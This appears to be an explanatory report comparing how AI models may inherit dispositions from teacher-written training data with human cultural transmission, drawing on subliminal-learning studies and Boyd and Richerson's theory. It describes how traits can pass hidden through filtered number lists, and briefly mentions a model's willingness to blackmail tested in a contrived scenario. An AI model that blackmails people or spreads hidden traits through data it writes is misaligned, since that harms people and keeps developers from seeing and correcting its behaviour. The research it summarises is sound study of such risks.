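# Do AI models inherit dispositions from the models that wrote their training data? A comparison with human cultural transmission

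## What does it mean for an AI model to inherit a disposition?

A large language model is a program that produces text, and it gets most of its behaviour from the text its developers train it on. People used to write nearly all of that text, but earlier models now write a growing share of it. A new model trained on their output may pick up dispositions that nobody meant to teach along with the skills its developers wanted. For example, it may overuse a certain word or be willing to blackmail.

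Children pick up habits that nobody deliberately taught them. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson developed a theory of how such habits pass between people and change as they do. Researchers can test whether something similar happens between AI models by training one model on another's writing and checking which of the other's dispositions it picks up.

In this report, a model inherits a disposition when it trains on what another model wrote and ends up with a tendency it would not otherwise have had. Developers also often make a new model by training an old one further. The new model then keeps many of the old habits because it is largely the same model, so we don't count habits kept this way as inherited.

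### How developers train a model

A language model is a network of simple processing units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called "weights". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the examples are text, the model guesses the next word of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word a little more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant.

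Post-training improves the model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on a smaller, chosen set of prompts and answers, and it learns to reproduce those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores may come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check.

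Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger and more capable. Some researchers have trained highly capable students on as few as 1,000 of a teacher's answers. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release about research in the journal *Nature*, describes distillation as a way to produce cheaper versions of a model.

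Every student starts from some existing model, and experimenters call that starting point the base model. (The term is slippery. Engineers also use it for the raw product of pretraining, whereas the base in an experiment on inheritance is often a finished chat assistant.)

Developers have other reasons for training on model-written, or "synthetic", data. The supply of human writing is finite, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the question of whether this could become the main bottleneck to building larger models. Synthetic data also works well in post-training, according to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), because a model can produce large amounts of material for a narrow purpose where human annotation would be slow or expensive. Anthropic, a leading developer, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training materials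 in its system card (a long technical disclosure) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

A model can also shape its successors without writing any of their training text. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, point out that models now filter pretraining text, label which of two answers is better and judge other models' outputs. Some of the influence is accidental, because developers collect text from the web, which increasingly contains chatbot output.

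### What counts as a disposition

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Research papers mostly use the terms "trait" or "propensity". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a propensity, which is what a system tends to do, from a capability, which is what it can do. It lists 28 propensities, including risk aversion and narcissism. The definition concerns only behaviour, so a model "prefers owls" if its answers favour owls, whether or not it feels anything about them.

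Ability and disposition are easy to confuse in a test. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* includes a contrived scenario in which a model has the chance to blackmail someone. The open model Olmo 3 did not do so, but its written reasoning almost never mentioned that blackmail was possible, and the researchers think it probably lacked the ability. Its low score is therefore weak evidence of a disposition to avoid blackmail.

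One odd answer is also poor evidence. Language models choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time, and small changes in wording make their answers vary more. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested a range of models on multiple-choice questions, with each question phrased six ways. On average, the models gave at least two different answers to between 15% and 30% of the questions.

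A model's habit shows in how often it does something. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models came to mention goblins in their metaphors. The company remarks that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, but the mentions called for an explanation because their frequency in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) borrows two checks from psychological testing: whether a model's answers agree when the same prompt is repeated ("sampling stability") and when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter ("perturbation stability"). The researchers offered models a choice between a fifty-fifty chance of 20 tokens and a sure sum of between 5 and 15. They presented each sum 50 times and calculated the sum at which the model was indifferent. Over repeated runs,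 this indifference point had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens for Claude Opus 5 and at most 0.034 for the three other current models. Opus 5's indifference point also shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sums together or one at a time. OpenAI's models became more stable between GPT-4 and GPT-5.6, so instability is not a permanent feature of the technology. The researchers acknowledge that stability in a token game may not predict what a model does with real tasks and tools.

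In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) found that propensities they had estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back. They are wary of the common practice of reducing a tendency to one score, because the score depends on which situations the test includes.

A test for an inherited disposition needs many answers to prompts that were not in the training data. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used 20 prompts that ask for a choice of animal without containing the word "owl". They took three answers per prompt from each student and fifteen per prompt from the base model. None of the base model's 300 answers mentioned owls. Because an answer can mention owls without expressing a preference for them, a human annotator read 340 of the answers blind, and agreed with the keyword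 count every time.

Whether a disposition shows up can also depend on the question. Feng and colleagues recommend combining direct questions about a favourite animal with everyday requests, such as one for a short story. When asked to name a favourite animal in one word, many of their student models answered "Qwen", the model's own name, but still mentioned the teacher's animal in ordinary replies.

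More serious dispositions should be measured the same way. Google DeepMind measured "date confusion", a model's doubt that the year is 2026, by giving it 800 prompts to summarise documents from that year and counting how often it expressed the doubt. It measured negative emotion by repeatedly telling the model it was wrong, scoring the intensity of the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10, and averaging the scores.

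None of these figures means much without a control. In one experiment in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a student whose teacher had a favourite animal picked that animal 40.4% of the time, but a control student whose teacher had no favourite picked it 30.5% of the time. Only the difference, about ten points give or take two, can be attributed to the teacher's preference. For this reason, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, compare each student with both the base model and a student of an untreated teacher. The base model gives the starting point, and the untreated teacher's student shows what training on that kind of data does by itself.

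Vo and colleagues warn that if a model's answers never mention owls, this shows only that the model did not express the preference on the prompts tested. The model may still have the preference, so they also examine the network's internal activity.

### Stated, displayed and hidden

A developer can easily make a teacher model that prefers owls, either by putting "You love owls" in the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, or by fine-tuning a model on a few dozen answers that name the owl. Suppose this teacher then writes training data for a student model. It could write three very different kinds of data.

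An owl-loving teacher model could write an essay explaining that the assistant's favourite animal is the owl. The disposition is then *stated*, because the data describes it. The teacher could instead write a few thousand chats in which the assistant, when asked about pets or night-time walks, ends up praising owls. The disposition is then *displayed*, because the chats show the preference in action, though they need not state it. Or the teacher could write lists of numbers. Feng and colleagues give an example in which the prompt supplies 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and the teacher continues with 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. A filter keeps only replies made up entirely of numbers in the right format. If a student trained on those replies still comes to favour owls, the transmission was *hidden*. Cloud and colleagues devised this experiment and used the term subliminal learning for the effect,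 in which a student acquires a disposition from data unrelated to it in meaning.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) calls data like the essay "declarative", because it only describes a behaviour in the abstract, and data like the chats "procedural", because it contains examples. Developers use both on purpose. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers trained a Gemini model first on documents about Gemini's traits, then on synthetic chats in which it demonstrates them. Declarative data can also matter when it concerns AI in general. For *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers pretrained models that differed only in what their data contained about AI systems, and the models that had seen hardly any such text misbehaved less often.

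The distinction between displayed and hidden dispositions is less clear than the owl example suggests. In a variant that Feng and colleagues also study, the teacher answers ordinary instructions in prose, and a filter removes every answer that refers to the thing the teacher favours. Later investigation found that human readers and AI judges could often still detect the preference in the remaining answers. Whether a disposition is hidden or faintly displayed in such data depends on how good the filter was and who is reading.

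The claim that models inherit dispositions "not explicitly encoded" in their data is ambiguous. It can mean that no human wrote the disposition down, or that the data does not show the disposition at all. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models fits only the first meaning. Nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to talk about goblins; the company had unknowingly rewarded metaphors with creatures in them. But when it searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

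The number lists contain no word to search for. Saying that the student's data does not show a disposition is a much stronger claim than saying that the data does not describe it, because data that does not show a disposition cannot describe it either. Evidence about goblins does not support the stronger claim. A human did write down the owl preference in the teacher's system prompt, but the student never sees that prompt. A developer who finds goblins in the data can at least try deleting them, but could not tell from reading the number lists which numbers to delete.

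Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that favourite animals and trees are simplistic traits, and that researchers still need to study how more complex traits might be passed on. A preference for owls is a useful simple test case because mentions of owls in a model's answers are easy to count.

### Four claims and the evidence each needs

Someone who says that models inherit dispositions may be making any of four claims.

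The most modest claim is that a disposition *passes once*, from a teacher to its student. Showing this requires a student that displays the disposition more often than both the base model and a control student, over enough training runs to rule out luck. It helps to vary only the teacher. Google DeepMind did so by keeping a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and changing which model wrote the answers. If a student's behaviour changes with the teacher, the prompts cannot be the cause.

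A disposition might pass once and disappear a generation later. To show that it persists, researchers need what Vo and colleagues call a lineage, a chain of models in which each produces the data that trains the next. Every generation should be a fresh copy of the base model, as it is in their design, because a single model trained for ten rounds could just be retaining what it learned in the first. Researchers must also avoid reintroducing the disposition partway through the chain. In Vo and colleagues' chains, only the original teacher trains on text about owls. A parallel chain that starts from a neutral parent shows what the measurements look like when there is no disposition to inherit.

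A disposition *spreads by selection* if the training process favours it over competing dispositions. If ten of a hundred teacher models prefer owls and the developer draws training data evenly from all of them, one would naively expect about a tenth of the next generation to prefer owls. If some step in the process favours owlish answers, such as a reward or a filter that happens to keep them, that share should rise. Boyd and Richerson call the human counterpart biased transmission, in which people adopt some variants more readily than their frequency alone would predict. A rising share is not enough to establish selection, because students may lean towards owls whatever they read. The evidence must also identify the step that favours owls and show that the same amount of data, chosen at random, produces no such rise.

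The last claim is that dispositions *build up*, as human technology has. Cumulative culture, as researchers of human evolution use the term, requires later generations to keep what earlier ones worked out and improve on it until the result exceeds what any individual could have invented alone. A preference for owls that grows from one answer in five to four in five has become stronger, but nothing has been added to it. A test for building up would therefore compare the last model in a lineage with a single model that had the same resources but no ancestors to learn from. A disposition must persist across generations to build up, but it can spread without persisting, since it could sweep one generation and vanish in the next. It is also unclear what improving on a fondness for owls would mean. The idea applies more easily to dispositions that can be judged better or worse, such as a way of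 working through problems.

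## How do Boyd and Richerson explain what people pass on?

Two of those claims, that dispositions spread by selection and that they build up, closely resemble claims Boyd and Richerson make about people. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), they borrowed a method from population genetics. A geneticist takes the share of a population that carries a gene, works out how that share changes in one generation, and repeats the calculation. Boyd and Richerson did the same for habits, beliefs and skills, changing the calculation where culture works differently from genes. For example, people can learn from friends and strangers as well as parents, and they have some choice about whom to learn from.

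Boyd and Richerson kept their mathematical models very simple. Culture has many more causes than a short formula can include, but they thought it was no progress to describe a poorly understood world with a model that was also poorly understood. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books agreed, and added that biologists had found complex models a waste of time.

### Culture and the forces that change it

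In *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, Boyd and Richerson (1996) define cultural variation as differences between individuals that exist because they learned different behaviour from others. Someone may be tall because of their genes, tanned because they live somewhere sunny, and a Portuguese speaker because the people around them speak Portuguese. Only the last is cultural. Boyd and Richerson think it is a mistake to count culture as part of the environment, as other researchers often do. Unlike a suntan, a language passes from person to person, so the number of people who speak Portuguese today affects how many will speak it in the next generation.

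Suppose every newcomer to a large population copies one person, picked at random, without error. If 30% of people have a habit now, about 30% of the next generation will have it too. Boyd and Richerson's theory is about what makes that share change.

Chance can also affect what people pass on, especially in small groups, where the only person who knows how to build a certain kind of boat may die before anyone learns from them. Natural selection acts on culture too, because some habits help people survive or reach positions in which others learn from them. This selection need not favour having children, since a childless teacher can influence hundreds of pupils. Boyd and Richerson suggest that this helps explain why birth rates fell in industrial societies, where people who put influence ahead of a large family were more likely to be imitated.

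*Guided variation* occurs when people change what they learned and pass on the changed version. A woman learns a bread recipe from her father, finds the loaf too dense, adds water, and teaches her children the wetter recipe. If everyone who bakes the bread makes the same correction, the whole population soon uses the wetter recipe, even though nobody has chosen between two recipes.

In *biased transmission*, people choose what to copy. Biased transmission depends on how much variety the population already has, whereas guided variation doesn't (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015, *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about*). If everyone bakes the same dense loaf, there is no better recipe to copy, but a baker can still improve the recipe by adding water.

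### Copying what looks better

Boyd and Richerson describe three main kinds of biased transmission. With *direct bias*, also called content bias, people respond to the variant itself. *Formalising prestige bias* (Nakata, Masumi and Toya, 2024) gives the example of a tennis player who sees various rackets and tends to choose a larger one, whoever owns it.

Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter, derives the formula for direct bias in *Model 3*, a chapter of an online tutorial. Let *p* be the share of players with large rackets, so that 1 − *p* have small ones. Each small-racket player meets another player at random. The chance that this other player has a large racket is *p*, and if so, the small-racket player switches with probability *B*. Large-racket players never switch back. The new share, *p*′, is therefore the old share plus the players who switch:

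*p*′ = *p* + *B*·*p*(1 − *p*)

If 10% of players have large rackets and *B* is 0.2, the increase is 0.2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.018, and the share rises to 0.118. At 50%, the same bias adds 0.05 in one generation, because there are many large rackets to see and many players still to convert. At 90%, the increase is back to 0.018. Starting from 10%, the share passes half in the twelfth generation and reaches 90% in the twenty-second. On a graph, this makes an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly at the end.

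Guided variation produces a different curve, which rises most steeply at the beginning because people who improve a habit by themselves don't need to meet anyone who has already improved it. Researchers have used this difference to argue that many real innovations spread by biased transmission, since S-shaped curves fit the spread of hybrid seed corn and of new ways to teach mathematics. Postage stamps spread across 37 European countries in a similar way, and so many postal services are unlikely to have invented them separately in such a short time. But Mesoudi warns that other processes, sometimes even purely individual learning, can also produce an S-shaped curve.

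The formula also shows that a favoured variant will eventually take over, however rare it is at first, as long as the population is large enough to make chance unimportant.

### Copying successful or admired people

With *indirect bias*, people choose whom to copy and acquire whatever that person does. Nakata and colleagues imagine a reader from another field choosing between two economics textbooks, one by a famous Nobel laureate and the other by someone the reader has never heard of. The reader will probably choose the laureate's book without being able to judge either.

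Learners would often do better to copy people who are good at the task, but success can be hard to see, so they use prestige as a substitute. They can judge prestige from a person's own traits, such as a job title, confident behaviour or style of dress, or by noticing whom everyone else is watching. Attention from others can increase a person's prestige further, because each new imitator makes that person look more worth imitating.

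People who copy a successful person can also pick up habits that had nothing to do with that person's success. Mesoudi allows for this in *Model 4*, the tutorial's chapter on indirect bias. Harmful behaviour can spread this way too. In another of Mesoudi's models, prestige bias contributed to copycat suicides.

Tamariz, Papa and colleagues (2023), in *Context congruence*, tested how much the source of a method affects whether people pass it on. They showed 64 young adults a row of seven connected gears and asked which way the last gear would turn if the first turned clockwise. Each participant learned one method from an expert and another from a peer. One method was to count the gears and check whether the total was odd or even; the other was to point at each gear in turn, alternating "clockwise" and "anticlockwise". The participants then passed on one method, either to a novice or to another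 peer. Overall, they chose the expert's method more often. They also tended to choose the method they had learned in a similar setting, teaching the expert's method to novices and the peer's method to peers. In computer simulations fitted to the results, the effect of setting was stronger than the effect of the expert's prestige.

Outside the laboratory, Go players have copied opening moves from successful players, and a field study found that women preferentially learned food taboos for pregnancy from their mothers and from prestigious older women. Archaeologists have also looked for indirect bias in arrowheads. Bettinger and Eerkens found that prehistoric arrowheads from Nevada came in a few uniform types, while those from California varied a lot. They argued that hunters in Nevada had copied the designs of successful or prestigious hunters, and that Californians had adjusted theirs by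 trial and error. This guided variation kept the Californian arrowheads diverse, presumably because different makers found different designs that worked. A later experiment by Mesoudi and O'Brien confirmed that the two processes can produce these patterns.

It is much harder to say how strong each force is. In *Not By Genes Alone*, Richerson and Boyd (2005) admit that the sizes of the forces in real cases "are scarcely known", and that they have "no idea" how many kinds of prestige-based imitation there are.

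### Copying the majority

*Conformist bias* is a tendency to adopt the most common variant more often than its frequency alone would predict. If 60% of people wear black shirts, a newcomer who copies a random person will wear black 60% of the time, and the share of black shirts won't change. A conformist will choose black more than 60% of the time. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* calls only the second newcomer a conformist, because only the second changes the share of black shirts, though a social psychologist might use the word for both. Even weak conformity eventually makes the more common variant universal.

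Mesoudi repeats Boyd and Richerson's derivation in *Model 5*, the tutorial's chapter on conformity. Each newcomer looks at three people picked at random, the smallest number that always gives a majority between two variants. The newcomer wears black if all three do, and doesn't if none do. If two of the three wear black, an unbiased newcomer wears black with probability 2/3 and a conformist with probability 2/3 + *D*/3, where *D* measures conformity from 0 (none) to 1 (always following the majority). If only one wears black, the conformist's probability is 1/3 − *D*/3.

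The chance of meeting three people in black is *p*³. The chance of meeting exactly two is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and of exactly one, 3*p*(1 − *p*)². Multiplying each chance by the probability of choosing black and adding up the results gives:

*p*′ = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)(2/3 + *D*/3) + 3*p*(1 − *p*)²(1/3 − *D*/3)

This simplifies to:

*p*′ = *p* + *D*·*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The last bracket is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below. With *D* at 0.3, a share of 0.60 rises to 0.614, while a share of 0.40 falls to 0.386. A share of exactly one half does not change, but any small chance shift will start it rising or falling. Two villages that start with slightly different shares of black shirts can therefore end up with opposite customs, and both customs will last although neither is better.

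Conformity also makes it harder for a better variant to spread when it is rare. Direct bias alone would spread a better variant however rare it was at first. If conformity acts on the same variant and the two effects add, a very rare variant can spread only when *B* is larger than *D*.

*Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* (Denton, Liberman and Feldman, 2022) uses the same rule for three demonstrators and extends it to any number of variants. The most common variant then takes over even if most people don't have it, as when three variants start at 40%, 30% and 30%. When learners observe more people and prefer rare variants, the variants' shares may never settle and can cycle or change chaotically.

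Experiments have found that people often conform, but not always. When researchers asked people which of several lines was the longest, participants conformed more strongly as the number of lines rose from two to six. When children compared arrays of dots, older children conformed to others' answers but young children went against them. Leading chess players also sometimes go against the majority. Lappo (2023) analysed decades of recorded games and found that players were less likely to choose certain moves because they were common.

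In population records, researchers have often treated an S-shaped relation between a variant's frequency and the chance of adopting it as the sign of conformity. In *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* (2016), Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues produced the same curve in a computer model without any conformist copying. Smaldino and colleagues later reran the simulations with assumptions that may be more realistic, and the curve mostly disappeared. An S-shaped relation is therefore some evidence of conformity, but an experiment that controls what each person sees is better evidence.

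### How culture accumulates

Biased transmission can spread a better arrow once somebody has made one. To get from a sharp stick to a poisoned arrow, people must keep each improvement and add to it.

Boyd and Richerson point out that culture is common among animals, but *cumulative* culture, which no individual could have invented alone, is rare in nature. Young rats come to like a food after smelling it on other rats' fur, and a review of foraging found 97 examples of cultural variation in animals as different as baboons, sparrows, lizards and fish. But a rat could have learned to eat the same food by itself. The !Kung San of the Kalahari have to know how to find water, track game and make arrow poison, and no one could work all of this out alone in a lifetime. The Inuit, with the same kind of brain, learn a completely different set of skills for living in the Arctic. As of 1996, birdsong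 was the only well-documented case of cumulative culture in other species, with some chimpanzee behaviour as a possible second.

The difference seems to depend on how animals learn. Suppose an early human, in a place with good stones, happens to strike two together and gets a sharp flake. Companions who spend time there may make the same discovery independently. Biologists call this local enhancement, and it can keep a tradition going for a long time. But if one talented individual finds a way to make better flakes, the improvement is lost when that individual dies, because everyone else starts from scratch. With *observational learning*, the young watch how the talented individual strikes the stone, so they begin with the improved technique and can improve it further.

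Boyd and Richerson caution that researchers may have missed cases of observational learning in animals, because most accepted a case only after ruling out every other explanation. Still, intelligence and group living don't seem to be enough for an animal to learn this way. Cebus monkeys use tools, live in groups and have plenty of chances to watch one another, yet laboratory studies suggested that they don't learn by observation.

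Boyd and Richerson argue that few species have observational learning, despite its usefulness, because it isn't very useful to the first animal that has it. Suppose an individual has a one-in-twenty chance of working out a skill alone, and a change in the environment makes the old skill useless once in a hundred generations, on average. The first imitator watches a random member of a population in which only 5% have the skill, so there is usually nothing to learn. Now suppose everyone imitates, and tries to work out the skill alone only when imitation fails. By Boyd and Richerson's formulas, an average of 84% then have the skill. Watching somebody is about seventeen times as likely to teach the skill, but the brain that makes imitation possible is the same burden in both populations.

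A second model, in which a skill improves in small steps, is closer to cumulative culture. A lone imitator can copy only the progress that somebody made in a single lifetime, but once imitation is common, a newcomer can copy the progress of many lifetimes. Natural selection can therefore preserve the capacity to imitate much more easily than establish it. Boyd and Richerson suspect that observational learning began as a side effect of something else, such as the ability to understand what others believe and want. That ability would have been useful from the start for predicting their behaviour.

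### Do people copy or reconstruct?

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that learners usually end up with roughly what the other person had. Almost everyone who tells the story of Cinderella remembers parts of it and rebuilds the rest, rather than repeating the words they heard. Sperber argues that people change what they learn far too much for selection to work as it does on genes, which are almost always copied exactly.

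Cinderella has still survived, Sperber argues, because different people rebuild the story in similar ways. People find the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother striking and remember them, so they keep appearing in new versions. He calls the forms that people's changes tend towards "cultural attractors". A tradition can therefore be stable even if nobody copies it faithfully, because the people who rebuild it have similar minds. The anthropologists Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer made related arguments. Boyer pointed out that gods and angels mostly think like people but have a few unusual traits, such as immortality, which makes them easy to remember and reinvent.

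In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) accept for the sake of argument that people copy inaccurately and reconstruct much of what they learn. They use three models to show that selection can still matter.

The first concerns beliefs about the Moon. Some people think that it has a mind, others that it is a big rock, and mixed beliefs are possible but hard to hold. In a simulation with 200 people, learners moved halfway from the belief they observed towards the nearer extreme. Rock believers were only about 5% more likely than mind believers to have others learn from them. The strong pull towards the extremes soon removed the mixed beliefs. After that, only the slight preference for rock believers could change the balance, and it eventually spread their view through the population.

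Their second model deals with mistakes in learning. Suppose there are two possible beliefs, and learners misread another person's belief 20% of the time. If everyone starts with the first belief and each newcomer learns from one person, 80% of the next generation will hold it, then 68%, then 61%, and soon the population will be split about evenly between the two. But if each newcomer observes ten people and adopts the belief that seems most common, about 98% of the next generation will keep the original belief. Learners still misread individuals as often as before, but conformity corrects most of these mistakes.

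The third model shows how skills can improve although learners usually do worse than their teachers. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Their results typically fall short by an amount *α*, but they also vary, with a spread *β*, so a few learners do better than the expert by luck. In a population of *N* learners, the average skill changes in each generation by:

−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

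Here ln *N* is the natural logarithm of *N*. More learners mean more chances of a lucky improvement, which everyone in the next generation can try to copy. If the typical shortfall is five times the spread, skills improve only in a population of at least 84 learners, and if it is six times the spread, at least 227. In this model, differences in what people learn help cumulative culture, whereas Sperber and Atran had argued that it could not survive if everyone learned something different. Henrich has also used the model to explain why people in Tasmania lost some of their technology over the last 8,000 years, after a sudden fall in population.

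Nicolas Claidière and Sperber replied that the Moon model makes selection look stronger than it is, because the belief that selection favours is already an attractor. If people most admired a mixed view of the Moon, the population would settle on whichever extreme was nearer to that view. The model also prevents anyone from escaping an attractor by chance. When Claidière and Sperber allowed people to escape, the outcome depended on the strengths of both selection and attraction. Acerbi and Mesoudi find this more convincing than Henrich and Boyd's conclusion, but think that neither side can settle the matter with models alone.

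Acerbi and Mesoudi also think that the two sides disagree less than it seems. Sperber and his colleagues sometimes use "attraction" for any change in a consistent direction, including the effects of conformity and prestige. In that broad sense, it is another name for cultural evolution. In the narrow sense, attraction means that people transform what they learn in similar ways. Acerbi and Mesoudi consider this identical to the guided variation that Boyd and Richerson modelled in 1985. The remaining disagreement is about how much of culture each process explains.

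Whether people copy or rebuild what they pass on depends on the kind of culture. Parents usually give a baby an existing name and leave it unchanged, so selection among names matters most. Storytellers rebuild a story when they retell it. Someone learning to tie a Windsor knot has to copy exactly, because getting nine of ten steps right produces a useless tangle and no hint of what went wrong. Even online, where copying can be perfect, people make changes when they have a chance. When Facebook users copied and pasted messages by hand, about 11% of copies contained a change. Some changes were political, as when conservatives turned a sentence about people who can't afford health insurance into one about government involvement in health care.

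How faithfully a story is passed on also depends on the level of detail. Tellers of Cinderella pass on the plot almost intact, but not the sentences. Attraction and selection can both act on the same tradition. Attraction may explain why so many cultures have stories about the undead, while selection explains why Dracula is more famous than other vampires.

In 2015 Acerbi and Mesoudi knew of only one experiment that had compared the two directly. Eriksson and Coultas had people retell stories from memory, and found that disgusting details survived better than bland ones. They then let other participants choose which stories to read and pass on, without changing them, and disgusting stories again did better. By the end, bland material had vanished when people chose between stories, but some of it remained when they retold them. Selection seems to have been the stronger force here, though retelling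 also favoured disgusting material.

Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, thinks both camps have claimed too much. Some supporters of attraction conclude that methods from population biology don't suit culture, and some supporters of selection treat transformation as a detail. In his simulations, either process could drive a trait to its maximum, so a trait's spread doesn't show which process was at work. He cites researchers who credited selection with the spread of regular past-tense verbs. They had shown only that the regular forms became more common, which would also happen if speakers kept regularising verbs they had learned as irregular.

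## Do people hand down dispositions that nobody states?

Boyd and Richerson assume in their formulas that people pick up one another's habits. To test whether people also pass on tendencies that nobody describes, psychologists have set up small groups in the laboratory and replaced the members one at a time, counting each replacement as a generation. If a habit outlasts the people who started it, and similar groups that never included those people don't develop it, the newcomers must have learned it from the group. Chains of language models have much the same design, with a fresh copy of the base model in place of each newcomer.

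### An exaggerated illusion

In a completely dark room, a single still point of light seems to move, usually by a few centimetres, because there is nothing to judge its position against. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif, in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935), noted that people see the movement even when they know the light is still. Sherif later asked people to estimate the distance after they had heard wildly exaggerated estimates from confederates posing as other members of the group. Most people gave similar estimates themselves.

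Jacobs and Campbell (1961) tested whether a group would keep exaggerating after the confederates had left. *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory* (Caldwell and Millen, 2010) describes one version of the experiment, which began with two confederates and one ordinary participant. Each announced an estimate of the movement to the others, with the confederates going first. After thirty rounds, a new participant replaced one confederate. After another thirty, the second confederate was replaced too. The replacements continued for ten generations.

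The exaggeration lasted about four or five generations after the last confederate had left (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008, *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*). In a group of three where the longest-serving member is always the one replaced, nobody in the fifth generation has ever met a confederate, so these participants had picked up the exaggeration from people who had themselves learned it. But the estimates gradually shrank, and in every version of the experiment they eventually returned to the level of control groups that had never included a confederate.

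Newcomers encountered the tendency to exaggerate in the large estimates they heard, but the confederates' script did not include telling anyone to exaggerate. The tendency was also narrower than a disposition, since Jacobs and Campbell measured only how people judged one light in one room.

The exaggeration probably faded because each newcomer could both see the light and hear the group. Jacobs and Campbell attributed this to "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction" (quoted in Caldwell and Eve, 2014, *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*). Boyd and Richerson would call this guided variation. Jacobs and Campbell concluded that any belief that lasts, even a superstition, must have some value of its own, because social influence alone could not sustain it.

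A later experiment by Zucker (1977) makes that conclusion look too strong. Zucker repeated the procedure with instructions that stressed participants' membership of an organisation, and they passed on the exaggeration much more faithfully, even though it was just as arbitrary as before. Fitting in with an organisation may have some value, but that would be a reason to agree with any estimate the group favoured.

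### Which habits last?

Weick and Gilfillan (1971) followed up this work by introducing different strategies for solving a task. Caldwell and Eve report that groups faithfully passed on an effective strategy for multiple generations but quickly abandoned a more complicated one. So a habit that an experimenter plants can last if it works and is easy to follow. But people can explain a strategy as well as demonstrate it, so this result is better evidence about which traditions last than about whether anybody has to state them.

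Young children sometimes copy actions that serve no purpose. Horner and Whiten (2005) had an adult show three- and four-year-olds how to get a reward out of an apparatus, including some unnecessary steps. The children copied every step, while chimpanzees left out the unnecessary ones. Flynn (2008) then passed the same task along eight chains of five or six children. By the last child, most chains had dropped the unnecessary steps and settled on the most efficient method. Caldwell and Millen caution that children may be less inclined to copy every detail from another child than from an adult, so the change of teacher could explain part of the loss.

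A disposition closer to a temperament can persist in a group without language. Menzel, Davenport and Rogers (1972) studied 19 captive chimpanzees in 17 successive groups of three, replacing the longest-standing member each time. The first two groups avoided two unfamiliar objects. One chimpanzee in the third group got used to one of the objects and began to play with it, and another in the fifth group did the same with the other object. Newcomers could watch the others play, and later groups went on playing with both objects even after these two animals had left. A chimpanzee's reaction to the objects depended more on the history of its group than on its own temperament.

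A habit may also last longer when people are unsure what would happen if they changed it. Caldwell and Eve tested this by asking people, in chains of five, to build the tallest tower they could from raw spaghetti and modelling clay. Each builder saw only photographs of the two previous towers. An experimenter had secretly built the first two towers in each chain, using a square design in some chains and a three-legged design in others. Every builder earned more for a taller tower, but half the chains were told that each tower would first have to survive about five minutes of structural tests. The experimenter actually left the towers untouched during that time.

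Expecting a test made people copy more. On average, their towers shared 53% of their features with the towers they had seen, compared with 39% in the other chains. The last three builders in each chain never saw the original towers. Their towers still resembled the original design more than chance would predict, but only if they expected a test. The square design led to shorter towers than the three-legged one, but people copied it about as faithfully, so even an inferior habit survived for a few generations.

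Like a student model, these builders learned from finished work and never heard an explanation. But their habit was visible in the design, which anyone could see in the photographs.

### Habits that follow rewards

In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties* (2004), Baum, Richerson and colleagues had groups of four students at the University of California, Davis, repeatedly choose between solving an anagram on a red card and one on a blue card. All four members had to agree on the colour. Each member earned 10 cents for a red anagram and 25 cents for a blue one, but after a blue one the group had to wait before choosing again. The wait was one, two or three minutes and stayed the same throughout a session. Every 12 minutes the longest-serving member left and a newcomer joined. Each session lasted 10 to 15 generations, and the researchers ran six sessions for each length of wait.

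An anagram took about a minute to solve, so members of a group that always chose red could expect to earn about $1.20 each per generation. Always choosing blue would earn each member about $1.50 with a one-minute wait, $1.00 with a two-minute wait and 75 cents with a three-minute wait. The students could not easily tell which color paid more, because some anagrams took much longer than others.

When the wait was three minutes, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With two minutes, the groups mostly preferred red, but two later made large shifts towards blue. With one minute, the groups leaned slightly towards blue and often changed their minds. Traditions were stronger when the choice affected earnings more clearly.

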